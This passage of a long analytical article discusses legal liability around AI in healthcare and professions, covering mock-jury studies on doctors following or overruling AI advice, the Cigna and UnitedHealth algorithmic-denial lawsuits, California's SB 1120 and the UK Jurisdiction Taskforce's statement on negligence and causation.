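In both years, the safest choice for an American doctor was to accept the AI's advice to give the standard dose. Price and his co-authors had expected the standard dose to protect a doctor whatever the AI recommended, but the public disagreed. In 2020, following the AI's recommendation raised a doctor's score by about 1.2 points whichever dose the doctor gave, while giving the standard dose raised it by only about 0.7. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice scored slightly lower than one who gave the unusual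 dose on its advice.

By 2023 both effects had shrunk among Americans, to about 0.4 and 0.3 points, and the last comparison no longer showed a significant difference. Tacconelli and colleagues call this a successful replication, which is fair for the pattern of results but not for their size. In 2020 a doctor who rejected standard advice scored 1.9 points below one who accepted it, and by 2023 the gap was 0.7. The public may have become warier of AI, or the two survey companies may have recruited different kinds of people.

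In both Tobia's and Bernstein's experiments, people judged doctors most harshly for rejecting advice that turned out to have been right. Tobia's results are less clear on whether agreeing with a mistaken AI protects a doctor, because the study had no version without AI to show whether agreement helped or disagreement hurt. Bernstein's first experiment included such a version, and disagreeing with the AI hurt doctors more than agreeing with it helped them.

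The dosage case also gave participants a standard dose, so they could judge the doctor's choice without the AI. The radiology cases had no such benchmark, so jurors may use an AI flag to infer what a competent radiologist would have seen.

### The pressure to agree

Grayson Baird, another of Bernstein's co-authors, expects AI to encourage defensive medicine, the practice of ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid blame. He told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then face the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests, he said, and everyone shares the cost.

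Suppose the radiologists in the worked example stop overruling the program and order a follow-up for every flag. Per 10,000 scans, they would find the nine or ten bleeds that careful reading would have missed, but they would also order 990 needless follow-ups, or about 104 for each extra bleed. That might be worthwhile if follow-ups were cheap and quick. For a stroke patient they may be neither, because a false alarm that nobody dares to reject can delay or rule out a drug the patient needs.

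These experiments did not measure whether radiologists order more tests, so Baird's warning is a prediction. Some evidence suggests that the worry affects how doctors work. Parikh and Lexa (2026) report in *Radiologist burnout* that some institutions permanently record the AI's findings on the image, and that some radiologists now explain in their reports why they disagree with a false flag. The practice slows them down and causes resentment, and Parikh and Lexa call it a low-value activity.

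A specific explanation for disagreeing with the AI can be useful evidence. A note that the program had marked a calcium deposit takes a few seconds to write, and another radiologist can compare it with the image years later. It shows that someone looked at the right place. A stock sentence saying that the radiologist "considered the AI output" doesn't show this, and if every report contains it, a jury will probably find out.

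*Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) describes interviews with ten physicians, one of whom feared that documenting whether they had accepted or rejected an AI recommendation could affect their liability. All ten were concerned about doctors relying on AI without thinking critically, which could itself be negligent. A doctor who worries about both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the AI's advice has no safe default, though the mock jury results suggest that agreeing with it is safer.

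More blame probably would not make doctors more accurate. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 licensed doctors ten written cases and a chatbot's diagnosis for each. Doctors told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6 per cent right, compared with 59.2 per cent in a control group. Those reminded of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI got 71.7 per cent right. Each group had only 24 doctors and nobody faced a real lawsuit, but the result suggests that prompting doctors to look again when they disagree with the AI improves accuracy more than a general threat of liability does.

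### From questionnaires to verdicts

AJMC reports that participants in Bernstein's second experiment were told to apply the "level of care, skill, and knowledge ordinarily used by radiologists". That is close to what a judge might tell a jury in a state that judges doctors by customary practice. But participants had to guess what radiologists ordinarily do when they disagree with an AI flag, because nobody told them.

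In a real trial, expert witnesses would answer that question. The patient's expert would probably show the scan on a screen and point to the bleed, which could hurt the radiologist more than any flag. The defence expert could explain how faint the bleed looked and how often the program raises false alarms. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their participants heard no opposing experts either, and that jurors might tend to side with whichever expert favoured the AI.

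Real jurors also deliberate. Suppose twelve jurors independently lean towards the patient at the rates in the second experiment. A majority would start on the patient's side in about 94 per cent of juries when the radiologist had read the scan once, and in about 47 per cent when the radiologist had read it twice. If the initial majority usually prevailed, deliberation would widen the gap between single and double readings from 22 points among individual jurors to about 47 points among juries. Deliberation could also shrink the gap, since one juror who asked how often the AI was wrong might change the discussion.

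Bernstein's participants could blame only the radiologist, whereas a jury may have to divide fault among several parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in four cases outside radiology, including a faked kidnapping and a deletion of business data. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault and had to divide the blame again. In 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the user or the victim rather than all of it going to the company that deployed the system. In 27 per cent of those answers, the user or victim took on more than a proportionate share. In a hospital the doctor is usually the user, so jurors who first blame the software may end up blaming the doctor.

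Lawyers and insurers negotiate settlements partly by predicting what a jury would decide, so these experiments could affect payments long before a real verdict supports or contradicts their results. They are a poorer guide to countries where juries don't decide malpractice claims. The German doctors rated the fictional doctor's decisions about 0.7 points higher than the American public did, and they were as forgiving of a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give an unusual dose as of one who followed its advice to give the standard dose.

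## Insurance doctors accused of approving algorithmic denials unread

In two American class actions, patients accuse the health insurers Cigna and UnitedHealth of letting software decide medical questions that the companies had promised to leave to doctors and other clinical staff. The patients suing Cigna say its doctors signed denials without opening a file, whereas the radiologists in the jury experiments had looked at the scan. Both companies deny the accusations. Judges have ruled only on which claims may go ahead and which documents the companies must hand over, so nobody has yet proved how the doctors worked.

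### How Cigna's PxDx system denied claims

Insurers can generally refuse to pay for care that is not medically necessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. That doctor is usually a medical director, a physician who works for the insurer and never meets the patient.

Cigna introduced its PxDx software, short for "procedure to diagnosis", more than a decade ago for common, low-cost tests and treatments. The company keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it considers each test or treatment necessary. When a treating doctor sends a bill, the software compares the procedure and diagnosis codes with the list. It pays the claim automatically if they match; otherwise, it marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.

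In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to former employees, Cigna's medical directors then signed the denials electronically in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

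Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, received one of the denials. His doctor had suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test, saying it was not "medically necessary". The medical director who signed his denial letter denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without question. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. It estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. An individual review would have cost more than that, so the plan would save money only if each denial took very little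 time.

### Cigna's answer

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In July 2023, three days after patients sued in California, Cigna Healthcare (2023) issued a statement defending the process. A longer reply on Cigna Healthcare's website made these points:

- PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes, and it involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning.
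- It applies to only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests.
- Cigna automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through it, and PxDx denials are less than 1 per cent of the company's total claims.
- The patient has already had the treatment, so a denial affects payment and not care.
- Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for the denied service.
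- The treating doctor can resubmit the claim with another diagnosis code, discuss it with a medical director or appeal.
- Medicare's administrators and other insurers use similar processes.
- The savings go to employers and other clients, and medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna also said a doctor individually reviews each claim whose codes don't match, and that it sends doctors no more than 50 of these claims at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their cases, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They said medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before deciding whether to approve a denial.

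Much of this is compatible with ProPublica's report. If the 300,000 denials were the 6 per cent of claims that Cigna did not pay automatically, the software checked about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million. The software could have paid most claims quickly while doctors signed the rest unread. Both accounts mention batches of 50 but differ over what the doctor did with them. The comparison with Medicare is weaker, because ProPublica found that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not deny payment on medical grounds.

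In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary. A program that compares codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. It is far less opaque than a sepsis score, since anyone with the list can see why it rejected a claim. A medical director could have checked its output by reading the patient's record.

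### Review time as evidence

The 1.2-second average is strong evidence if it is right, because nobody can read a diagnosis, a coverage policy and a patient's circumstances in that time. That average and Cigna's description of what its doctors reviewed can't both be accurate for most claims.

ProPublica saw a company spreadsheet that credited one medical director with 121,000 PxDx cases in the first two months of 2022, and former Cigna doctors said the figures counted denials. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had about 9.5 seconds per claim. Even if Cigna is right that the 1.2-second figure is wrong, it could therefore have difficulty showing that she considered each patient. The calculation fails if the spreadsheet counted something other than individual denials, and Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

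An average can also hide differences between claims. A doctor who spends 0.2 seconds on each of 49 claims and 50 seconds on the fiftieth averages about 1.2 seconds per claim. That doctor has properly considered one patient in fifty, perhaps because something unusual stood out. A court would need the log for each batch to distinguish this doctor from one who never paused.

Cigna's best defence of its doctors' speed is that many of these decisions are identical. If a policy covers a chemical peel only for certain diagnoses, a doctor who knows the policy doesn't have to reread it for every patient. That is reasonable when the diagnosis code is enough to decide the claim, but less so when the code leaves out the reason for a test, as it apparently did for van Terheyden, whose doctor had ordered the test because of his symptoms.

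More review time does not guarantee a better decision. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show an earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test was how his doctor had found it. An outside reviewer decided that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. Few patients reached that stage; Cigna had estimated that only 5 per cent would appeal a PxDx denial.

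### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

Most of the plans in the California case fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law that governs benefits from private employers. Six patients sued under ERISA and California's unfair competition law. They alleged that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, but used PxDx to decide instead.

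When the suit began, a Cigna spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that the company could not confirm that PxDx had affected the plaintiffs. That doubt proved justified for three of the eventual six, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that the company had sent none to these three. They offered no contrary evidence, so they could not challenge the system.

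In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed two of the three claims to proceed.

| Claim | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Unpaid benefits, under ERISA | Dismissed for all six, because none had identified a plan term that entitled them to payment |
| Breach of fiduciary duty, under ERISA | Survived for the three whose link to PxDx Cigna had not disproved |
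| Unfair competition, under California law | Survived for two of those three; the third, Randall Rentsch, had sued too late |

A fiduciary under ERISA must run a plan according to its terms and in its members' interests. Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because doctors used the software. Drozd assumed that Cigna was entitled to the most deference in interpreting its own plan, but still held that Cigna's reading conflicted with the plan's plain language, which did not let software decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

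Drozd also rejected Cigna's argument that its doctors satisfied a California statute requiring a licensed professional to make such denials. At an average of 1.2 seconds per request, he reasoned, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. This reasoning comes close to treating review time as a test of meaningful oversight. Drozd decided that just pushing a button would break the promise. He did not decide whether Cigna's doctors did only that, because a judge must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true on a motion to dismiss.

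The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint. By August 2026 only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs, so the California claim now depends on Dababneh. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides told the court that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. They are sharing this work with a similar Connecticut case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*. They proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a class of patients, with the argument over that request continuing into March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027.

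### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The Minnesota case concerns patients whose coverage ended while they still needed care. Several have died, and their estates are among the plaintiffs. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled Americans. These plans may pay for a stay in a skilled nursing facility after a patient leaves hospital. UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth that forecasts how long a patient will need such care.

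The plaintiffs allege that the company cut off coverage based on those forecasts, overriding the judgement of patients' own doctors. Their complaint alleges that managers set staff a target of keeping nursing stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length and disciplined those who missed it. If so, reviewers may have had time to read a file but no freedom to act on what they found. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and calls the accusation a "faulty premise".

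In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into a contract. According to the law firm AGG, he dismissed the rest, including negligence per se, which treats breaking a statute as carelessness. The federal Medicare Act overrides most state law about these plans. The two contract claims survived because the judge could decide them by reading UnitedHealth's documents, which stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. DLA Piper (2025) explains that this separated the use of AI from whether the patient should have received the benefit.

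UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in September 2025. Six months later, she ruled on what the company had to disclose in *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
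|---|---|
| Policies and training for skilled nursing claims since January 2017, before it adopted nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, where it does not use the tool |
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and whether the company designed it to supplant doctors | The tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Evaluations, pay and discipline of the care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
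| Projected savings on this kind of care from buying naviHealth | Its overall revenue and profits |

She also ordered the company to hand over its internal AI Review Board's records on the tool. UnitedHealth said it had already identified the medical directors who reviewed the named plaintiffs' claims. Their names show whom to question, but not how closely each doctor read the file. Elkins cited a 2024 Senate report that found the company's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase makes the company's records relevant, though a policy change or stricter human reviewers could also have caused it.

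Her refusal to order disclosure of the source code follows from the kind of claim that survived. The plaintiffs have to show who made the decision, and they may be able to do so using staff targets and emails, without proving the forecasts were inaccurate. In a negligence case about the same tool, its accuracy would matter a great deal.

In May 2026 the court gave UnitedHealth more time to produce the documents. By August the company was trying to add a late defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices a company has filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the deadline had passed over a year earlier.

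### Why these are not malpractice claims

A patient can sue a treating doctor for malpractice because the doctor took on their care, but a medical director who reviews a bill usually has no such relationship with the patient, and PxDx claims are reviewed after treatment is over. ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans, is a further obstacle. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), the Supreme Court held that patients in employer plans could not use a Texas law to sue insurers for carelessly refusing coverage, even though they said the refusals had physically injured them. Drozd also cited decisions barring negligence claims over lost benefits from such plans. The California claim avoided this bar only because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance.

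The difference affects what the patient has to prove. Suppose a careful review costs $200, a wrongly denied test costs the patient $350, and one denial in five is wrong. The expected loss is $70 per denial, so under the Hand formula the insurer could argue that reviewing every file was not worth the expense. An insurer that has promised that a doctor will decide can't make that argument, because it must keep the promise even when doing so costs more than it saves. Cigna could also have paid many of these bills without review, as it had before.

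An insurer can break its promise of review even when the denial was medically correct, and it may have kept the promise if its doctor read the file carefully but reached the wrong answer. The patient's loss still affects which remedy the court chooses. If a proper review would have produced the same denial, the patient may recover little money. An order requiring the company to change its process, which the *Kisting-Leung* plaintiffs also want, would then be more useful.

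A doctor who signs denials faces less immediate legal risk than a clinician at the bedside. Both suits name only companies as defendants, and the company would pay any judgment. A licensing board may still review the doctor's decisions. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an Arizona appeals court held that the state's medical board could review an insurance medical director's refusal to approve gallbladder surgery, because he had made a medical decision. Other states may not treat such decisions as practising medicine. A medical director who denied thousands of claims unread would have trouble defending the denials as medical judgements, and if they were not, the insurer would have broken its promise.

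### California's SB 1120

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), also called the Physicians Make Decisions Act, allows only a licensed physician or a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues to deny or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. It took effect in January 2025. That rule was not new, since the *Kisting-Leung* plaintiffs had already relied on it, but SB 1120 added specific limits on what Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers* describes as "artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools". "Other software tools" probably covers PxDx, even if Cigna is right that it is not an algorithm.

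Brown and Grimm (2025), in *Healthcare AI 2025*, write that California's law prohibits denials based "solely" on AI, requires a licensed professional to review and decide each case, and requires insurers to document how they reached the decision. According to Open Minds' *California Requires AI-Assisted Medical Necessity Decisions To Be Supervised*, the professional must have reviewed the patient's medical history and other records. Some summaries make the law sound weaker by emphasizing the ban on denials based solely on AI. If that were the whole rule, an insurer could argue that one click from a doctor satisfied it.

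That requirement should rule out a signature after 1.2 seconds, since nobody can review a medical history that quickly. It should also rule out a slower signature from a doctor whose screen shows only codes. But the law does not specify how long or how thoroughly the doctor must read. A reviewer who opened each file for ten seconds and accepted the software's answer could claim to have complied, and a regulator would have to argue about what counts as reviewing.

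Requiring a minimum review time would not solve this, because a doctor can leave a file open without reading it. A record of which documents the doctor opened, along with a reason specific to the patient, would be harder to fake. State insurance rules like SB 1120 generally do not apply to plans that employers fund themselves, and the Medicare Act would probably prevent patients like those in *Lokken* from relying on the law.

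Regulators could also count how often reviewers disagree with the software. If 1% of flagged claims deserved payment, a medical director who handled 60,000 in a month should have approved about 600. A director who approved none would have to explain why, even if each file had stayed open for a long time.

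## The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on using AI and failing to use it

Cigna and UnitedHealth could lose their cases because their plan documents promised that clinical staff would make the decisions. Most professionals have made no such promise, so a client or patient harmed by their use of AI has to rely on the ordinary law of negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, from July 2026, is the fullest official attempt to explain how that law applies. It is an expert opinion on English law, not a ruling.

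### Authorship, status and scope

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. Six barristers drafted the 130-page statement with advice from eight other lawyers and academics. Sir Geoffrey Vos chaired the Taskforce as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. According to 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published*, two other senior judges are members, and the drafters consulted the public in January and February 2026.

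The statement does not bind any court. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its disclaimer that it "is not intended to be legal advice". But Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the Taskforce says English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. A judge deciding an AI case would probably start from this one too, but would also have evidence and opposing arguments from a real dispute, which the drafters lacked.

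The Taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, "autonomous" in the draft meant that the output is hard to predict from the input, the reasoning is opaque and the user has limited control. A language model fits that description, but Cigna's code-matching PxDx software probably does not. Whether a tool counts as AI matters little, because a professional can also be negligent in using a simple tool.

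The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's main conclusion is that existing law is enough. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes the Taskforce's view that there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply to AI failures. Although less convincing on causation, the argument is convincing on breach, because the court judges how a person used the machine, and courts have judged people's use of other tools for centuries.

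### Choosing, understanding and checking a tool

The statement applies the Bolam test, which compares a professional with a responsible body of peers, to the whole use of a tool and not only to reading its output. Courts will need expert evidence about what competent practitioners do. Clyde & Co quote the statement's view that reasonable care is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

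*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the failures that the Taskforce thinks could make a lawyer negligent. They include failing, before the work begins, to investigate a system or test whether it suits the task. Lawyers also need to understand a tool well enough to explain how it helps the client. A lawyer who uses AI to estimate a claim's chances of success without telling the client is probably in breach, but telling the client does not excuse careless work. A lawyer may also be negligent for handing over an output without reviewing it.

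The duty to review is easy to apply to the invented rule in *Cork v Smith*, which the supervisors could have looked up. A doctor cannot check a sepsis score that way, so the duty is much harder to apply, and the earlier duties to choose and test the tool give patients more protection.

Vos (2024) had anticipated this difficulty two years earlier in *Damned if you do and damned if you don’t*, predicting that machines would produce work that people would find hard, expensive or even impossible to check. He advised caution about any output that a human cannot evaluate. He also asked how a court could decide that using a 99 per cent accurate system was careful but using a 95 per cent accurate one was not. A single accuracy threshold would not work, because the kind of error also matters. A program that wrongly orders five harmless repeat tests per hundred patients may be safer than one that misses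 a single cancer.

### Liability for failing to use AI

In the same speech, Vos said people were surprised when he first suggested professionals might be liable for not using AI. The Taskforce has now adopted the idea. The test, as Legal Futures quotes it, is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism "should have used AI in that context".

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the statement's three examples. A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud in more transactions than people could review individually. A solicitor with a large volume of documents does not advise the client to consider an AI-assisted search.

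In these examples, the radiologist's tool is assumed to be extremely effective, the auditor has no practical alternative, and the solicitor only has to raise the possibility. They therefore don't establish that a professional must use AI whenever it performs slightly better.

American courts faced a similar question about radios in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the weather forecasts. Four other tows took shelter, and at least three of their masters had heard a forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand, who later wrote the *Carroll Towing* formula, held the tugs at fault. He reasoned that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

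The Washington Supreme Court applied this reasoning to doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen two eye doctors for years about trouble with her contact lenses. When she was 32, one of them measured the pressure in her eyes and found glaucoma, which had already caused permanent damage. Experts on both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court held the doctors negligent anyway because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. Washington's legislature soon passed a law intended to limit the decision, and few courts elsewhere have followed it.

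The Hand formula shows why *Helling* is harder to apply than it looks. Suppose that losing one's sight does $1 million of harm and that the test always prevents it. At 1 case in 25,000, the test is worth $40 per patient, well above its $10 price. But suppose it also gives a false alarm for 2 per cent of healthy patients. If each false alarm costs $200 to investigate, the full cost rises to about $14 per patient, and the test is still worthwhile. If each costs $2,000, the full cost is about $50, which exceeds the benefit. A court deciding whether a radiologist should have used an AI system therefore needs to know the cost of its false alarms as well as its price.

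Under *Bolitho*, English judges can also reject a common practice if it has no logical basis. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999), in which a small risk of serious harm made it indefensible not to refer a patient for further investigation. A radiologist sued for not using AI could therefore lose even after proving that most colleagues do not use it either.

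Custom will probably protect most professionals who do not use AI yet. DAC Beachcroft point out that adoption, resources and support differ across the legal profession, which makes a standard that includes AI hard to predict. Hospitals differ in the same ways. A doctor cannot use a system that the hospital has not bought, so a claim about its absence would have to concern the hospital's decision. Claims against individuals will be strongest where the tool is already installed and competent colleagues use it every day.

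### Declining to defer to a better machine

A professional who has a duty to use a tool does not necessarily have to follow its advice. If the tugs had carried radios, their masters could still have weighed the forecast against the sky and the barometer. Berz argues in the *Medical Law Review* that a doctor does not breach the duty of care merely by declining to defer to a machine that is more accurate than the average doctor.

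She starts from what a doctor could reasonably know. A doctor cannot learn from published accuracy figures whether the training data resembled the patients on the ward. She cites a study in which hospital prediction models failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Even reliable figures usually measure the machine against an average doctor, and the doctor using it may be better than average.

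The table shows how much this matters by adding two more accurate doctors to the earlier example, in which the tool was right for 95 per cent of patients and the doctor for 85 per cent. Each doctor's mistakes are again assumed to be independent of the tool's.

| Doctor's accuracy alone | Chance that the tool is right when they disagree |
|---|---|
| 85% | 77% |
| 93% | 59% |
| 97% | 37% |

The best doctor in the table would do worse by always deferring to the tool, even though the tool might be more accurate than most of the department. But few doctors know their own accuracy on a particular task, and many probably overestimate it. A court should want some evidence before it accepts that the defendant was more accurate than the tool.

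Berz would recognise a duty to use a tool once three conditions hold. Regulators must have approved it. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the National Health Service, must have endorsed it. And its users must have enough information about its purpose, data and limits. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to give a reason. Sufficient reasons would include the tool being unavailable, the patient being outside the group it was designed for, or the patient refusing it, but not general unease.

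She adds that a doctor has to follow a particular recommendation only if they can understand in clinical terms why the tool made it. For example, the screen might show which features of a tumour raised the risk score, how uncertain the score is and whether the patient differs from those in the training data.

This condition is the weakest part of Berz's argument. An explanation can be clear and still misdescribe how the program reached its answer, and Berz accepts that such aids sometimes overwhelm doctors. Her condition would also excuse a doctor who ignored a well-tested tool only because it gave no reasons. If nine in ten of the program's warnings had proved correct in the doctor's hospital, ignoring one without investigating would be hard to defend under *Bolitho*.

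Berz also argues that the law is concerned with the particular patient, not the average. That is true, but a doctor who knows nothing unusual about a patient has only averages to go on, as when prescribing most drugs. Her point is much stronger for patients from groups on which the tool has performed badly or is untested.

A more workable duty would be to respond to the disagreement. The doctor could repeat the scan, order another test or ask a colleague, and would not have to accept the machine's answer. Berz similarly proposes second opinions for high-stakes conflicts, and says doctors may at least have to engage with high-confidence advice from a validated tool.

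She applies the same approach to doctors who follow a tool. In her example, a program fails to flag a brain tumour, the doctor investigates no further and treatment comes too late. Relying on a tool that NICE has endorsed would normally be reasonable. It would be less reasonable if the patient's history or other tests pointed to a tumour, or if the manual warned against using the program for such cases.

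The Taskforce's example of the radiologist and Berz's example of the doctor conflict less than they first appear to, because the Taskforce assumes that the tool is extremely effective, while Berz asks how a doctor is supposed to know that. Official endorsement of a tool would answer her question in many cases, and would give expert witnesses something firmer to rely on than a manufacturer's claims.

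### Hospitals and non-delegable duties

If the doctor acted reasonably and the tool was wrong, the patient has no negligence claim against the doctor. The hospital is not vicariously liable for the tool's error either, because vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for another person's wrong, and English law does not treat an AI system as a person. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers whether it should. For now, a hospital is vicariously liable only if an employee uses the AI carelessly.

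The Taskforce's final statement includes another basis for a patient's claim, which was not in the draft. A hospital has a non-delegable duty to its patients, so it stays responsible for their care even when someone else provides part of it. In the statement's example, an NHS Trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it has undertaken to provide. According to Mills & Reeve, the Trust can then seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 statute.

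Mishcon de Reya read this as making the Trust liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool. That should help a patient if a program misreads their scan because the developer mislabelled the training images. The patient can sue the hospital and leave it to pursue the developer.

Liability is less clear if nobody was careless. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court described a non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. A good tool will still miss some tumours, as good radiologists do. Hospitals do not pay for every tumour that a careful radiologist misses, so making them pay for every one that a careful developer's program misses would make the law stricter about software than about doctors. Some people would welcome that, since the hospital can spread the cost, but it would go further than English courts usually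 have.

The Taskforce also considers whether a machine's autonomy could break the link between a person's carelessness and the harm. It compares AI with a child, whose actions usually do not release a careless adult from liability, even when the child acts deliberately. By that reasoning, a hospital that carelessly installed an unsuitable program could not defend itself by arguing that the program made its own unpredictable decision.

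### Proving that AI caused the harm

The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, welcomed the Taskforce's work but wanted clearer rules on causation. Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said it needed to be "easier to legally prove what caused AI harm", according to CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026).

Suppose a doctor carelessly enters the wrong age for a patient into an AI program, and the program then misses the patient's infection. To prove causation, the patient must show that the program would probably have caught the infection with the right age, and nobody can work that out by reading the program's millions of internal numbers.

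The Taskforce accepts that opacity can make causation difficult, but concludes that the problems are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields (quoted by Mishcon de Reya). It offers several ways to deal with these problems.

The most useful evidence comes from an experiment in which an expert enters the right age and sees what the program does. If its answers vary, the expert can run it a thousand times and count how often it detects the infection. Nobody can do this with a human doctor, who cannot forget the outcome and examine the patient again. The Taskforce is right in this respect, and an opaque program may even be easier to test than a person's judgement. The experiment works only if someone has kept the original data and the same version of the program.

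When a defendant's breach has caused a gap in the evidence, a court can treat the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. This happened in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where an employer had failed to take the noise measurements that would have shown whether its ships were damaging a worker's hearing. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would consider a similar approach if a developer should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable. But the defendant must have had a duty to create or keep the record. As Berz explains, a missing call log did not help the claimant in *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), because the defendant had no such duty.

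The statement also discusses material contribution to damage, a doctrine that can apply when several careless parties each contribute to one injury. Suppose a patient will suffer brain damage if treatment is more than three hours late. A developer's error, a hospital's faulty installation and a doctor's oversight each delay it by two hours, so treatment is six hours late. Each defendant could argue that its own mistake made no difference, because without it treatment would still have been four hours late and the patient would still have been injured. Material contribution stops all three from escaping liability with this argument, and the Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why the doctrine should not apply to AI.

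This doctrine covers an injury that would still have happened if any one defendant had avoided their mistake but, as Mandagere explains, would not have happened if all of them had. Mills & Reeve describe it as covering harm that "would have occurred in any event", which is true only in the first sense. If the patient would have suffered brain damage even with prompt treatment, nobody is liable for it.

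Material contribution helps when harm has several known causes. In the example, the length of each delay is known. The doctrine does not help if nobody can tell whether the program's error delayed treatment at all.

The Taskforce suggests that the black-box nature of AI might lead a court to take an approach similar to the one in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). In that case, workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it, and science could not show which exposure was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for the workers to show that an employer had materially increased the risk.

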